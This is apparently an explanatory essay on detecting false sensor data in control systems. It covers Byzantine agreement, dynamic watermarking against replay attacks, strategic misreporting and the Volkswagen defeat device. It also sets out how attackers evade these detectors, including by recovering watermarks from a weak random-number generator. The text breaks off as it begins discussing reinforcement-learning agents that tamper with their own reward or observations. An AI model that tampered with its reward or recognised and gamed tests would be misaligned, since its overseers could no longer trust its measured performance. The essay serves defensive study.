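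Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants. The first receives the order to attack, but the second tells him that the order was to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent different orders. The first must attack in case the commander is loyal. If the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant reasons in the same way and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things. With a third lieutenant, each could follow the majority of the three versions of the order he receives.

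The numbers differ because secure state estimation has only one recipient, which the theory assumes to be reliable. A false thermometer can send that recipient only one reading at a time, and the recipient does not have to agree with any other computer. The generals' problem applies if several computers must act on the same value and a faulty unit can send each of them a different one. Tolerating one faulty unit then requires at least four computers.

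Signatures remove the need for $3f+1$ generals, because a lieutenant can show the others the commander's signed order and cannot forge a different one, but they do not reduce the number of sensors needed. If a room is at 20 degrees and two of its three thermometers send signed readings of 26, every computer can verify the signatures and still agree on the wrong temperature.

### Counting causes instead of sensors

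All these guarantees depend on $q$. An engineer cannot determine $q$ from the readings and has to estimate it from what an attacker could reach or what could fail. This estimate is easiest to justify when the sensors fail independently. Two of the three vanes on the XL Airways A320 froze, so no estimator designed for one false sensor could have helped.

Adding sensors gives little protection against failures with a shared cause. For the three thermometers with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared failure, adding two more raises the number of false sensors the estimator can tolerate from one to two, but it lowers the chance of exceeding that number only from about 13 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000.

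A more cautious approach is to put sensors that a single cause could corrupt into one group, and let $q$ be the number of groups that may be false. The proof with two explanations also works for groups, so every difference must change more than $2q$ of them. The A320's three vanes would count as one group, which alone allows neither detection nor correction. Adding the weight calculated from take-off weight and fuel as a second group allows detection. Correction would require a third independent source, perhaps an angle of attack calculated from the aircraft's pitch and flight path. But engineers can group sensors only by the shared causes they have thought of.

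### Protected sensors and networks without a centre

Protecting a few sensors can relax the limit of one half. If an attacker cannot alter a certain sensor, the estimator can distinguish any two states that produce different readings on it. Only states that produce the same readings on every protected sensor still have to produce different readings on more than $2q$ of the others.

In *Secure Fusion Estimation Against FDI Sensor Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen, Weng and colleagues (2022) assume that some sensors are protected and set no limit on how many of the others may be false. They pair each unprotected sensor with protected ones and estimate its error along with the state. But if the error can take any value, the unprotected reading helps to estimate only the error and does not improve the estimate of the state. Any improvement has to come from assumptions about the attack,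 and Chen and colleagues assume, for instance, that the false signal is uncorrelated with earlier states. This approach also makes the protected sensors the obvious targets for an attacker.

*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) uses secure sensors to identify which of the others are false. It combines the secure sensors' readings with a prediction from the model to find the set of states the plant could be in. If the model and its error limits are right, any other sensor whose reading fits none of those states must be false.

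Many sensor networks have no central estimator. Each node keeps its own estimate, corrects it with its own sensor and moves it towards the estimates its neighbours send. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (Huang, Polycarpou and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who alters the messages on some of the channels between nodes. The attacker can give different neighbours different versions of the same estimate, as a traitor can in the Byzantine generals problem.

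In the network that Huang and colleagues study, each node tests its sensor's reading against its own estimate and against each estimate it receives. A node can therefore check a neighbour's estimate only in the quantities its own sensor measures. The researchers derive the conditions under which an attacker can make the estimation error grow without limit while all these tests give normal results, in some cases without controlling every channel.

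In their first defence, each node measures the distance between its estimates and its neighbours', including estimates of quantities its own sensors cannot check. They prove that this stops most but not all of the attacks. For the rest, they encode the messages on selected channels with a matrix that changes over time, so an attacker who does not know the current matrix cannot inject a false signal undetected. Encoding every channel would take a lot of resources, so they also give a procedure for choosing the channels that matter most to security.

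## Can a controller test its sensors by acting on the plant?

The passive monitors described so far only compare readings with a model or with one another. A controller can also disturb the plant slightly and check whether its sensors report the disturbance. This catches some attacks that passive monitors miss, especially replay attacks like Stuxnet's. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* announcement, for a talk by Bruno Sinopoli, compares the attack to intruders playing back old security video. A guard who suspects this can switch on a light and see whether the picture brightens.

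### Why old readings look normal

*Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) describes readings recorded in steady operation as statistically correct. Replaying them can therefore get past ordinary residual tests.

One might expect the commands to give a replay away, since the controller is issuing new commands and the readings respond to old ones. But the controller computes its commands from the readings. Mo and Sinopoli worked out when this hides the attack. Let $L$ be the feedback gain, so that the command is $L$ times the estimated state, and let $K$ be the Kalman gain, here the share of the residual that the filter adds to its estimate when a reading arrives. With $\hat{x}[k]$ for the estimate just before reading $\tilde{y}[k]$,

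$$\hat{x}[k+1] = (A+BL)(I-KC)\,\hat{x}[k] + (A+BL)K\,\tilde{y}[k].$$

The same equation held during the recording, with the same readings. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the estimate now and the estimate at the matching moment of the recording, the readings cancel and

$$\Delta[k+1] = (A+BL)(I-KC)\,\Delta[k].$$

If the matrix $(A+BL)(I-KC)$ is stable, $\Delta$ decays to zero and the residuals converge to those of the recording, which raised no alarm the first time. If the matrix is unstable, $\Delta$ grows until it triggers the alarm.

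The one-temperature room keeps 95 per cent of its warmth per step, and feedback cuts this to 50 per cent. With a Kalman gain of 0.2, the product is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. If the estimate is two degrees out when the replay begins, the mismatch is 0.8 degrees after one step and 0.13 degrees after three. With one temperature and one thermometer, the product is always stable because both factors lie between −1 and 1. Larger plants can have an unstable product even when the loop and the filter are each stable, but a designer who chose the gains to make the product unstable would probably have to accept worse control.

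### Secret noise and what it costs

Mo and Sinopoli counter this by adding a small random signal $e$ to each command. The filter accounts for $e$, so the residual doesn't change when the sensors report true measurements. A replayed recording contains the response to old values of $e$ and lacks the response to the current ones, and both errors show up in the residual. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues compare this physical watermark to a nonce in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*. A nonce is a random number that one computer sends another to make sure the reply is new.

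The noise also disturbs the plant. Engineers often measure control performance by the LQG cost, a weighted average of squared deviations and squared commands, and any watermark raises it above its minimum. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks with two pumps and two level sensors, and averaged the results of 1,000 trials. To illustrate how a replay can be detected at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, they used a watermark that raised the LQG cost by 30 per cent. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) treats the choice of watermark as an optimisation problem, where the aim is the best detection for a given loss of performance.

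### Two averages that a false sensor cannot match

An attacker need not replay anything. He can simulate the plant and report the simulation. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, prove a result that covers any strategy a sensor might use, starting with the plant

$$x[t+1] = a\,x[t] + b\,u[t] + w[t+1], \qquad u[t] = g_t(z^t) + e[t].$$

Here $w$ is a random disturbance with variance $\sigma_w^2$, $z$ is what the sensor reports (an honest sensor reports $x$ exactly), $g_t$ is the control law applied to all the reports so far, and $e$ is the secret noise, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The sensor may know everything except the values of $e$. The controller checks two long-run averages:

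$$\text{average of } \big(z[t+1] - a z[t] - b g_t(z^t) - b e[t]\big)^2 = \sigma_w^2,$$

$$\text{average of } \big(z[t+1] - a z[t] - b g_t(z^t)\big)^2 = \sigma_w^2 + b^2\sigma_e^2.$$

The first test subtracts the watermark and checks that only ordinary disturbance remains, while the second leaves the watermark in and checks the total of the two. Let $b = 1$, $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 0.5$, and let the control law use only the latest report. With an honest sensor, the average is then 1 in the first test and 1.5 in the second.

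| What the sensor does | First average (should be 1) | Second average (should be 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the truth | 1 | 1.5 |
| Replays old readings | 2 | 1.5 |
| Simulates the plant with no watermark | 1.5 | 1 |
| Simulates the plant with an invented watermark | 2 | 1.5 |
| Simulates the plant with half the usual disturbance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Watches the plant and swaps its best guess of the disturbance for invented noise | 1.33 | 1.17 |
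| Simulates the plant with the true watermark, which has leaked | 1 | 1.5 |

The replay fails the first check because subtracting the new watermark from data that never contained it adds variance, but it passes the second because the old watermark has the right size. A simulating sensor can tune its invented noise to pass either check but not both, since the first requires a variance of 0.5 and the second requires 1.5.

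The sensor that watches the plant is harder to rule out. It can work out the sum $e + w$ at each step but not how much of the sum is watermark. Call its distortion $v$, the amount by which the report departs from what an honest disturbance would have produced. With these variances and Gaussian noise, the sum is on average two thirds disturbance and one third watermark, so any $v$ built from it correlates twice as strongly with $w$ as with $e$. Subtracting the first check from the second shows that the average of $ve$ must be zero. The average of $vw$ must then be zero as well, and all that remains of the first check is

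$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v[t]^2 = 0.$$

A false sensor that goes undetected can therefore add only distortion with zero average power. If the plant is stable, the gap between the reports and the truth also has zero average power, so the plant performs as well as reported. Satchidanandan and Kumar extend the result to plants with many sensors, all of which may be false and may coordinate their reports. In the example, testing the sensor this way raises the room's mean-square temperature deviation by 50 per cent, from 1.33 to 2.

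### What the theorem leaves open

The version for many sensors assumes that the sensors measure the whole state and that the actuators are uncompromised and can push the state in every direction independently. Suppose the room has an air temperature and a wall temperature, each with a thermometer, but its only heater warms the air, so the watermark never reaches the wall directly. An attacker who controls both thermometers can replace the wall's real disturbances with invented ones of the same size in the reported readings, adjust the air readings to match, and pass every check.

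Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, cover plants with several inputs and incomplete measurements, but only for a specified family of attacks that is wider than replay. They also consider steady wind, which pushes a vehicle to one side and can look like a false sensor. They include a model of the wind in their test and show that badly designed tests cannot distinguish wind from a false sensor.

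If the plant is unstable, an attack can also do great harm while $v$ has zero average power. In the unstable reactor, the false reading that grows along with the temperature deviation has $v = 0$ at every step after the first, so it passes both checks. Weerakkody and colleagues explain that watermarking fails against zero-dynamics attacks and other injections whose effect on the residual does not depend on the controller's commands. These attacks add a false signal to the genuine reading, which still contains the response to the watermark. A covert attack also leaves that response in place.

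Non-Gaussian disturbances require a stronger watermark. The proof needs the sensor's best estimate of $w$ to be a fixed fraction of the sum, and Satchidanandan and Kumar guarantee this by drawing the watermark from the same distribution as the disturbance. The watermark must then be as strong as the disturbance, so the random forcing on the plant has $\sqrt{2}$ times its former standard deviation. With Gaussian noise, the watermark can be as weak as the designer likes.

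### How long the test takes

Detection with a weak watermark is slow, however. The table gives the number of steps before the shift expected from a replaying sensor reaches three standard deviations of the test's ordinary variation with an honest sensor. The variance test is the first of the two averages. The correlation test multiplies each residual by the watermark that should have been in it and averages the products, which should give zero. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) uses the same correlation to explain how a replay can be detected.

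| Watermark variance (disturbance = 1) | Rise in mean-square deviation | Steps with the variance test | Steps with the correlation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 18 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 450 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 1,800 | 180 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 45,000 | 900 |

Cutting the watermark's variance tenfold makes the correlation test ten times slower and the variance test a hundred times slower. Neither test is good at detecting a thermometer that reads three degrees low, so a watermark is a supplement to the ordinary tests. The bias adds only 0.0225 to the first average and would take about 36,000 steps to detect there, whereas a plain average of the residuals would reveal it in about 400.

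An average over all time also misses a short burst of false readings, however harmful, so Satchidanandan and Kumar suggest repeating the tests over a moving window. They add that the controller can never permanently declare a sensor honest, because the sensor may be a "sleeper agent" that behaves well for years. In their simulation, a sensor turned malicious at step 4,500, and the windowed statistic began to rise at about that time.

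The length of the window affects which attacks the test detects. In the example above, with an 18-step window, the alarm needs the first average to rise by 1. Suppose the thermometer's error grows by three degrees once every 18 steps and fades at the room's own rate in between. Each jump raises the windowed average by an expected 0.5, usually too little for an alarm, yet the thermometer soon reads between about 2 and 5 degrees low at all times. A 72-step window would expose the pattern, but a longer window takes longer to detect a sudden attack.

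The controller may also have to switch sensors in response to a test. Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests*, consider a vehicle with an accurate satellite sensor that an attacker can reach and a coarser on-board sensor that the attacker cannot. A test with a fixed false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would abandon a good sensor about once in every hundred checks. Hespanhol and colleagues assume that every disturbance has a known maximum size, and derive thresholds for finite records under which a good sensor causes only finitely many false alarms. The thresholds also determine how large an attack can stay hidden in the long run. After each switch to the protected sensor, the controller has to keep using it for a minimum time, because rapid switching between two stable loops can make the system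 unstable.

### Robots, testbeds and cameras

Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, tested the method on a wheeled Segway robot following a path. They compared four detectors: the chi-square test, CUSUM, a weighted average of past residuals, and dynamic watermarking with a sliding window. One attack generated false residuals with exactly the same distribution as normal ones, so a chi-square test could not detect it. Only the watermark test consistently detected attacks of this kind, and the added noise did not make the robot follow its path less accurately. In simulation, an attacker could do about the same amount of damage without raising an alarm under all four detectors, so the watermark's advantage is that it detects additional kinds of attack.

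Results on an industrial-control testbed are less encouraging. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017), the detector missed a replay attack when there was no watermark. Even with a stationary watermark, whose statistics never change, the test statistic stayed below its threshold most of the time if the attacker had first learned a model of the plant. Varying the watermark's statistics over time improved the odds of detection only slightly. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS* (2022) reports an implementation on WADI, a water-distribution testbed, and *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) mentions one on a laboratory transport system and a later one on a real self-driving vehicle.

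Real vehicles and robots are nonlinear, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) replaces the linear model with bounds on how much the plant's output can change for a given change in input, and uses them to weigh detection against lost performance. The method adds the watermark to the existing command, so the controller does not have to be redesigned.

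A camera is even harder to test, because no equation predicts the next image. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, train one network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and another to predict how the list will change after a given command. When an attacker replays old images, the old and new watermarks both add to the variance of the prediction error, to a first approximation, as they do in the table of sensors above. This approximation assumes that the replayed images come from a situation similar to the present one, and that the prediction network's own errors are too small to hide the watermark. A learned policy sets the watermark's strength from the current image and the detector's confidence. They test the method on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target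 while avoiding a person's moving arm. If evidence of an attack persists, a supervisor brings the robot arm to a smooth stop using joint sensors, which they assume have not been tampered with.

### Changing the plant, or coding its sensors

Weerakkody and colleagues propose exposing covert attacks with a moving target, which is equipment whose response to the plant keeps changing according to a secret sequence. Imagine a second thermometer whose output is the room's temperature deviation times a factor that changes at each step to a new value between 0.5 and 1.5. The controller knows the factors, but an attacker doesn't. If he covertly warms the room by three degrees, he can subtract three from the ordinary reading, but the amount to subtract from the second could be anything from 1.5 to 4.5 degrees.

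The researchers tested a fuller version on the simulated tanks, with four extra state variables and two extra sensors. An attacker who knew the changing parameters added 1 or 5 volts to the pump commands and moved the water levels by up to tens of centimetres without being detected. An attacker who knew only the parameters' statistics added 0.2 or 0.3 volts and was detected with the levels less than 3 centimetres off, even with a false-alarm probability of one in ten million. This second attacker did not try to learn the parameters from the readings. The researchers expect that doing so would help little while the parameters change at every step, but real hardware might require slower changes, which would give the attacker more time to learn them.

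The extra equipment could be a simple circuit with variable resistors and capacitors, attached to a generator or a reactor. The plant could also switch among several modes of operation. Switching can let an estimator identify more false sensors than the limit for a fixed plant, but the unplanned changes probably make control worse. The analysis also assumes that the attacker does not use the commands and readings he intercepts.

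Coding the sensor's output does not disturb the plant, because the controller decodes each value to recover the original reading. In *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks*, Ferrari and Teixeira (2020) pass each reading through a filter before transmission and switch filters over time. In the simplest version, the sensor multiplies a reading of 20 degrees by 1.1 and sends 22, and the controller divides by 1.1. If an attacker replays the 22 after the factor has changed to 0.8, the controller decodes it as 27.5. Like message authentication, coding does not protect against someone cooling the thermometer with an ice pack.

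### Manoeuvres chosen to expose a false sensor

If a few sensors are safe from attack, the disturbance that the controller adds need not be random. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* describes a method that checks suspect sensors against protected ones. It calculates the set of readings that an attacker could send without triggering the alarm. As long as this set overlaps the set that the protected sensors allow, a false reading may pass as true. The controller therefore chooses an extra command, within a fixed limit, that pushes the two sets apart. They separate because the protected sensors record the command's effect on the flight, which the attacker's false readings omit.

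The simulated case is a drone whose satellite receiver and lidar both give false readings, while its inertial unit and barometer are safe. Calculations before the flight certified that an extra acceleration above 2.94 metres per second squared would separate the sets, but could not certify this for one below 1.47. The researchers allowed 2. Against the weaker of two attacks, the method exposed the satellite receiver after 17 steps (1.7 seconds) and the lidar after 46 (4.6 seconds). Against the stronger attack it took 7 and 14 steps, because larger falsifications put the readings further from the true values. The extra acceleration is about a fifth of gravity, so the manoeuvre is suitable only when there is already reason to suspect the sensors, and the simulation begins it only after the detector's output looks suspicious.

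### What has to stay secret

| Method | What the attacker must not know | What must be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The current noise values, and so the exact commands | Actuators |
| Moving target | The seed that generates the changing parameters | The added equipment |
| Coded outputs | The filters in use | The sensor and its surroundings |
| Active exposure | The extra command | The protected sensors |

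The watermark's secret is the hardest to keep, since every command contains it. An attacker who can read the commands can simulate the plant with the true watermark and pass both of Satchidanandan and Kumar's checks, as in the last row of their example. So the link to at least some actuators has to be encrypted. A moving target can work even if the attacker reads and alters every command and reading, as long as he doesn't have the seed, but the operator and the equipment have to share that seed securely. Active exposure can work even if the attacker knows the plant, the control law and the alarm threshold. However, the extra command is chosen by optimisation, not at random, so an attacker who could also see the protected sensors' readings might be able to calculate it.

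In all four methods, the defending side holds the secret, usually in the controller. The methods protect a controller from false sensor readings but offer no protection against a controller that falsifies readings itself.

If the random-number generator is weak, an attacker can work out the secret watermarks without a leak. Weerakkody and colleagues describe an insider who knows the plant and has a record of past commands and readings. He filters the record to recover the old watermarks, then inverts the formula that made them Gaussian to get the generator's raw output. If the generator is linear congruential, a common simple type, he searches the possible values of one constant, perhaps as few as $2^{32}$, and solves for the other two by algebra. He can then predict every watermark until someone changes the key.

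## What if whoever supplies the measurement has a stake in it?

Secure state estimation assumes nothing about what an attacker wants, so it allows a false sensor to report anything. Many measurements come from people who would like a somewhat different decision, rather than from broken sensors or attackers. *Estimation with Strategic Sensors* (Farokhi, Teixeira and Langbort, 2014) gives the example of a shopkeeper who misreports travel times to the traffic app Waze so that it sends more drivers past the shop. Because such a person wants something specific, a controller can calculate how much weight to give the report.

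### A tenant who wants a little more heat

Suppose a landlord sets the heating in a flat, but only the tenant knows how much heat it needs. Let $m$ be the need, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (none) to 1 (the heater's full output). The landlord wants the heat supplied, $y$, to equal $m$, while the tenant wants it to equal $m + b$, where $b$ is a bias of 0.1 that the landlord knows about. Each loses the square of the difference between the heat supplied and the heat they want. The tenant's report affects her loss only through the heat the landlord supplies, and nobody can check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

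The tenant's reports cannot stay exactly honest. If the landlord took each one at face value, she would add 0.1 to it. Once he learned to subtract 0.1, she would add 0.2, and the numbers would soon be meaningless. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that some information survives in a coarser form. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

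With two intervals, the tenant reports either "below $a$" or "above $a$", and the landlord supplies the average need in that interval, $a/2$ or $(1+a)/2$. A tenant whose need is exactly $a$ must be indifferent between the two reports, so the heat she wants has to lie halfway between the two supplies:

$$a + 0.1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1+a}{2}\right), \qquad a = 0.3.$$

The landlord supplies 0.15 after a low report and 0.65 after a high one. A tenant who needs 0.25 would like 0.35. She truthfully reports a low need because 0.35 is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, the only larger amount on offer.

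The same reasoning with more intervals shows that each must be $4b$ longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, so the most informative equilibrium has two messages. In general, $N$ messages are possible only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$.

| Tenant's bias | Most messages possible | Landlord's root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |
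| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |

The tenant never tells an outright lie in any of these equilibria, yet even a bias of 0.01 causes an error almost six times as large. The landlord may also do worse than in the table, because there is always another equilibrium in which he ignores all reports and the tenant has no reason to make them informative.

The lost detail hurts the tenant too. Her average loss is the landlord's mean squared error plus $b^2$, which comes to 0.041 with two messages. It would be 0.010 if she always reported her exact need and he believed her. Before learning how cold the flat is, she would gladly promise to be honest, but once she knows, she would want to exaggerate.

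### Sensors that commit to a rule

A sensor might keep such a promise, for example if its software is fixed and the controller can inspect it. A tenant who could commit this way would choose complete honesty, because she can reduce the landlord's error but cannot change $b^2$.

Farokhi and colleagues study a sensor that chooses its reporting rule first, knowing that the receiver will then calculate the best estimate for that rule. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, whereas Crawford and Sobel's is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side moves first. The sensor knows the state $x$ and wants the estimate to equal $x + \theta$. Unlike the tenant's fixed bias, $\theta$ is random and private, so the receiver cannot subtract it.

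In the simplest example, $x$ and $\theta$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The sensor's best message is then $1.618x + \theta$. The table compares this with other rules the sensor could commit to.

| Message | Receiver's mean squared error | Sensor's mean squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| The truth, $x$ | 0 | 1 |
| The estimate the sensor wants, $x + \theta$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
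| The sensor's best message, $1.618x + \theta$ | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The sensor does best by putting more weight on the truth than its own objective would suggest, because the receiver discounts less truthful messages. Even if the sensor's target estimate is unrelated to $x$, its best message still reduces the receiver's error from 1 to 0.72. Farokhi and colleagues conclude that the receiver always benefits from using the message.

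That conclusion depends on the commitment. In the example, the receiver turns the best message into an estimate of about $0.72x + 0.45\theta$. Once the sensor has observed a particular $x$ and $\theta$, it could usually bring the estimate closer to its target, $x + \theta$, by sending a different message.

An honest but noisy second sensor provides another measurement and makes the strategic sensor's best message more truthful. If the second sensor's noise also has a variance of 1, the error using that sensor alone would be 0.50. Applying Farokhi and colleagues' formulas to this case gives $2x + \theta$ as the strategic sensor's best message, and the error with both sensors falls to 0.17.

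Adding more strategic sensors can make the estimate worse. Farokhi and colleagues find an equilibrium in which this happens when each sensor has its own independent $\theta$ and all report at once. With more sensors, the estimate improves instead if each sensor assumes that the others will copy its rule. The analysis covers only messages that are linear in what the sensor knows, so this is not a general law, but it is a reason not to treat sources with a stake in the estimate like thermometers with independent faults.

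### A test that software could recognise

In the Volkswagen emissions case, the instruments were accurate. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car's emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) stayed within a limit while it ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. According to the US Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* of six managers, Volkswagen staff realised they could not design a diesel that would both meet the stricter limit due in 2007 and attract enough buyers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognised the test, ran the emission controls properly during it, and cut them back on the road, where NOx sometimes reached 35 times the limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a figure of up to 40 times.

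The inputs to Volkswagen's software included steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The regulators' test signal was public, unlike a secret watermark, so the software could respond to it.

According to the indictment, the software in cars with larger engines injected less of the urea solution that removes NOx, which let the company fit a smaller tank and leave more room in the boot. The software also seems to have malfunctioned. In 2012, engineers suspected that some cars had stayed in test mode on ordinary roads and that the extra strain was breaking parts of their exhaust systems.

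The evidence that exposed the scheme came from a small project at West Virginia University. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, funded it with an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team drove three diesel cars on routes in California with a portable instrument measuring the exhaust. They also ran two of the cars through the official test in California's certification laboratory. The table gives average NOx in grams per kilometre; the limit was 0.043.

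| Test | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
| San Francisco streets | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that Vehicles A and B were Volkswagens. The portable instrument could not explain the gap. When the team compared it with the laboratory's equipment on Vehicle B, it measured 0.015 and the laboratory's equipment measured 0.018. Cold engines could not explain the gap either, because every road test began with the engine warm, while the laboratory cycle included a cold start, which normally raises NOx.

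The road tests found high emissions but did not prove that anyone had cheated. Vehicle C exceeded the limit almost tenfold on the mountain road. Vehicle B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, although it met the limit on flat stretches. Thompson and colleagues suggested several possible causes for Vehicle B's results, including an undersized catalyst and a strategy for saving urea. Proof came after regulators pursued the discrepancy. In September 2015, Volkswagen disclosed a second engine calibration intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The company later agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

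Within a week of publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it was adding evaluations designed to find defeat devices, as US law calls this kind of software (statement reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). European officials had begun earlier, and by 2014 a working group was already preparing to add on-road tests to the approval of new cars (ICCT 2014). These tests became compulsory for new models in September 2017. Five years after the scandal, nobody could yet rule out undiscovered defeat devices, according to ICCT (2020).

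### Changed readings and changed relations

Suppose a landlord pays a caretaker according to the temperature in a building's log. Let $g$ be the temperature of the rooms, which is what the landlord cares about, $m$ the temperature of the air around the thermometer, and $y$ the number in the log. The total error is

$$y - g = (y - m) + (m - g).$$

If the caretaker writes down a false number, he changes the reading, and the error is in $y - m$. If he puts a small heater beside the thermometer, the reading is accurate, but he changes its relation to the goal, and the error is in $m - g$. Calibrating the thermometer or authenticating its messages would reduce only the first kind of error. Volkswagen's error was of the second kind. In the highway figures for Vehicle A, $y - m$ was close to zero and $m - g$ was about −0.59 grams per kilometre.

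In *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (2006), the economist Charles Goodhart states his law as the tendency of any "observed statistical regularity" to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He first made the remark as a humorous aside about central banks at a conference in Sydney in 1975, as he recalls in an account reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018). The economic shocks of 1973 and 1974 might have weakened many of the relationships that central banks used for prediction, but the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the measures of money that the banks had chosen as targets.

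A measurement can stop being informative without any deceit. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the regularities that make a measurement informative are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In an unheated building, for example, the indoor temperature is a good guide to the weather. Once a thermostat holds the rooms at 20 degrees, the indoor temperature is no longer a good guide, even though the thermometer works perfectly.

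Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in the 1970s that the more a government relies on a number to make decisions about social programmes, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, police forces judged by the share of crimes they solved could leave complaints unrecorded, which changed the reading. In another, contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores were correct but no longer indicated what the pupils had learned.

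Campbell's second claim, that the goal itself can be harmed, goes further than Goodhart's law. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved crimes, including some he probably hadn't committed. These confessions improved the police's figures but made the justice system worse.

### Where the remedies fail

Penalties can make the tenant's report useful again if someone later measures her true need. Suppose she pays $c(r-m)^2$ for reporting $r$ when the need is $m$, and the landlord subtracts a fixed amount $s$ from every report. She chooses $r$ to minimise

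$$(r - s - m - b)^2 + c\,(r-m)^2.$$

The landlord's correction is exactly right when $s = b/c$. With $c = 1$, she exaggerates by 0.1, he subtracts 0.1 and learns her exact need, at least while there is room on the scale to exaggerate. With $c = 0.1$, she would have to exaggerate by 1, the length of the whole scale. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2004) shows in a related model that as the penalty for misreporting shrinks, the outcome approaches that of Crawford and Sobel.

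The landlord also has to know the bias. If it is 0.2 and he assumes 0.1, then with $c = 1$ his estimates are 0.05 too high. The method fails completely if nobody measures the true need, or if the tenant can influence that measurement too, as the Colorado farmers did with their rain gauges. Large penalties deter little if detection is unlikely, since a 1 per cent chance of paying $4.3 billion has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $43 million.

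Unannounced tests keep a source from behaving well just while it is being tested. If software recognised a fraction $q$ of all tests, Vehicle A's average on the laboratory and highway figures would be $0.022q + 0.614(1-q)$, so the software would have to recognise more than 96 per cent of tests to keep the average below the limit. Surprise doesn't help if the source can detect the measurement itself, and an instrument attached to the exhaust pipe is hard to hide from a driver. A surprise test can also be unrepresentative. One drive through San Francisco would have made Vehicle C look almost compliant and missed its emissions in the mountains.

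An independent instrument helps when it measures something closer to the goal. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were teaching. But California's laboratory was also independent of Volkswagen, and it recorded low emissions because the cars' software reduced them during the test. The road tests revealed the higher emissions because they changed the driving conditions as well as the instrument.

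People can also dispute whether a measurer is independent. After the West Virginia laboratory tested two Fiat Chrysler diesels on the road, the company objected that a law firm suing it appeared to have commissioned the work, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. Fiat Chrysler also complained that the laboratory would not discuss its report. A client with a stake could be selective about which cars, routes and results it makes public, though its stake does not make the readings wrong. Outsiders need the full data to check for this selection.

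## Why would a learning agent tamper with its own reward or observations?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns the control law instead of having a designer write it. The agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Designers use this method when they can recognise a good result but can't specify how to reach it.

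The reward is itself a measurement. An instrument has to observe the plant, and a program or a person has to turn the observation into a number. With $y[k]$ for the reading and $R$ for the reward function, the agent maximises the expected total of

$$r[k] = R(y[k]), \qquad y[k] = C\,x[k] + v[k] + a[k],$$

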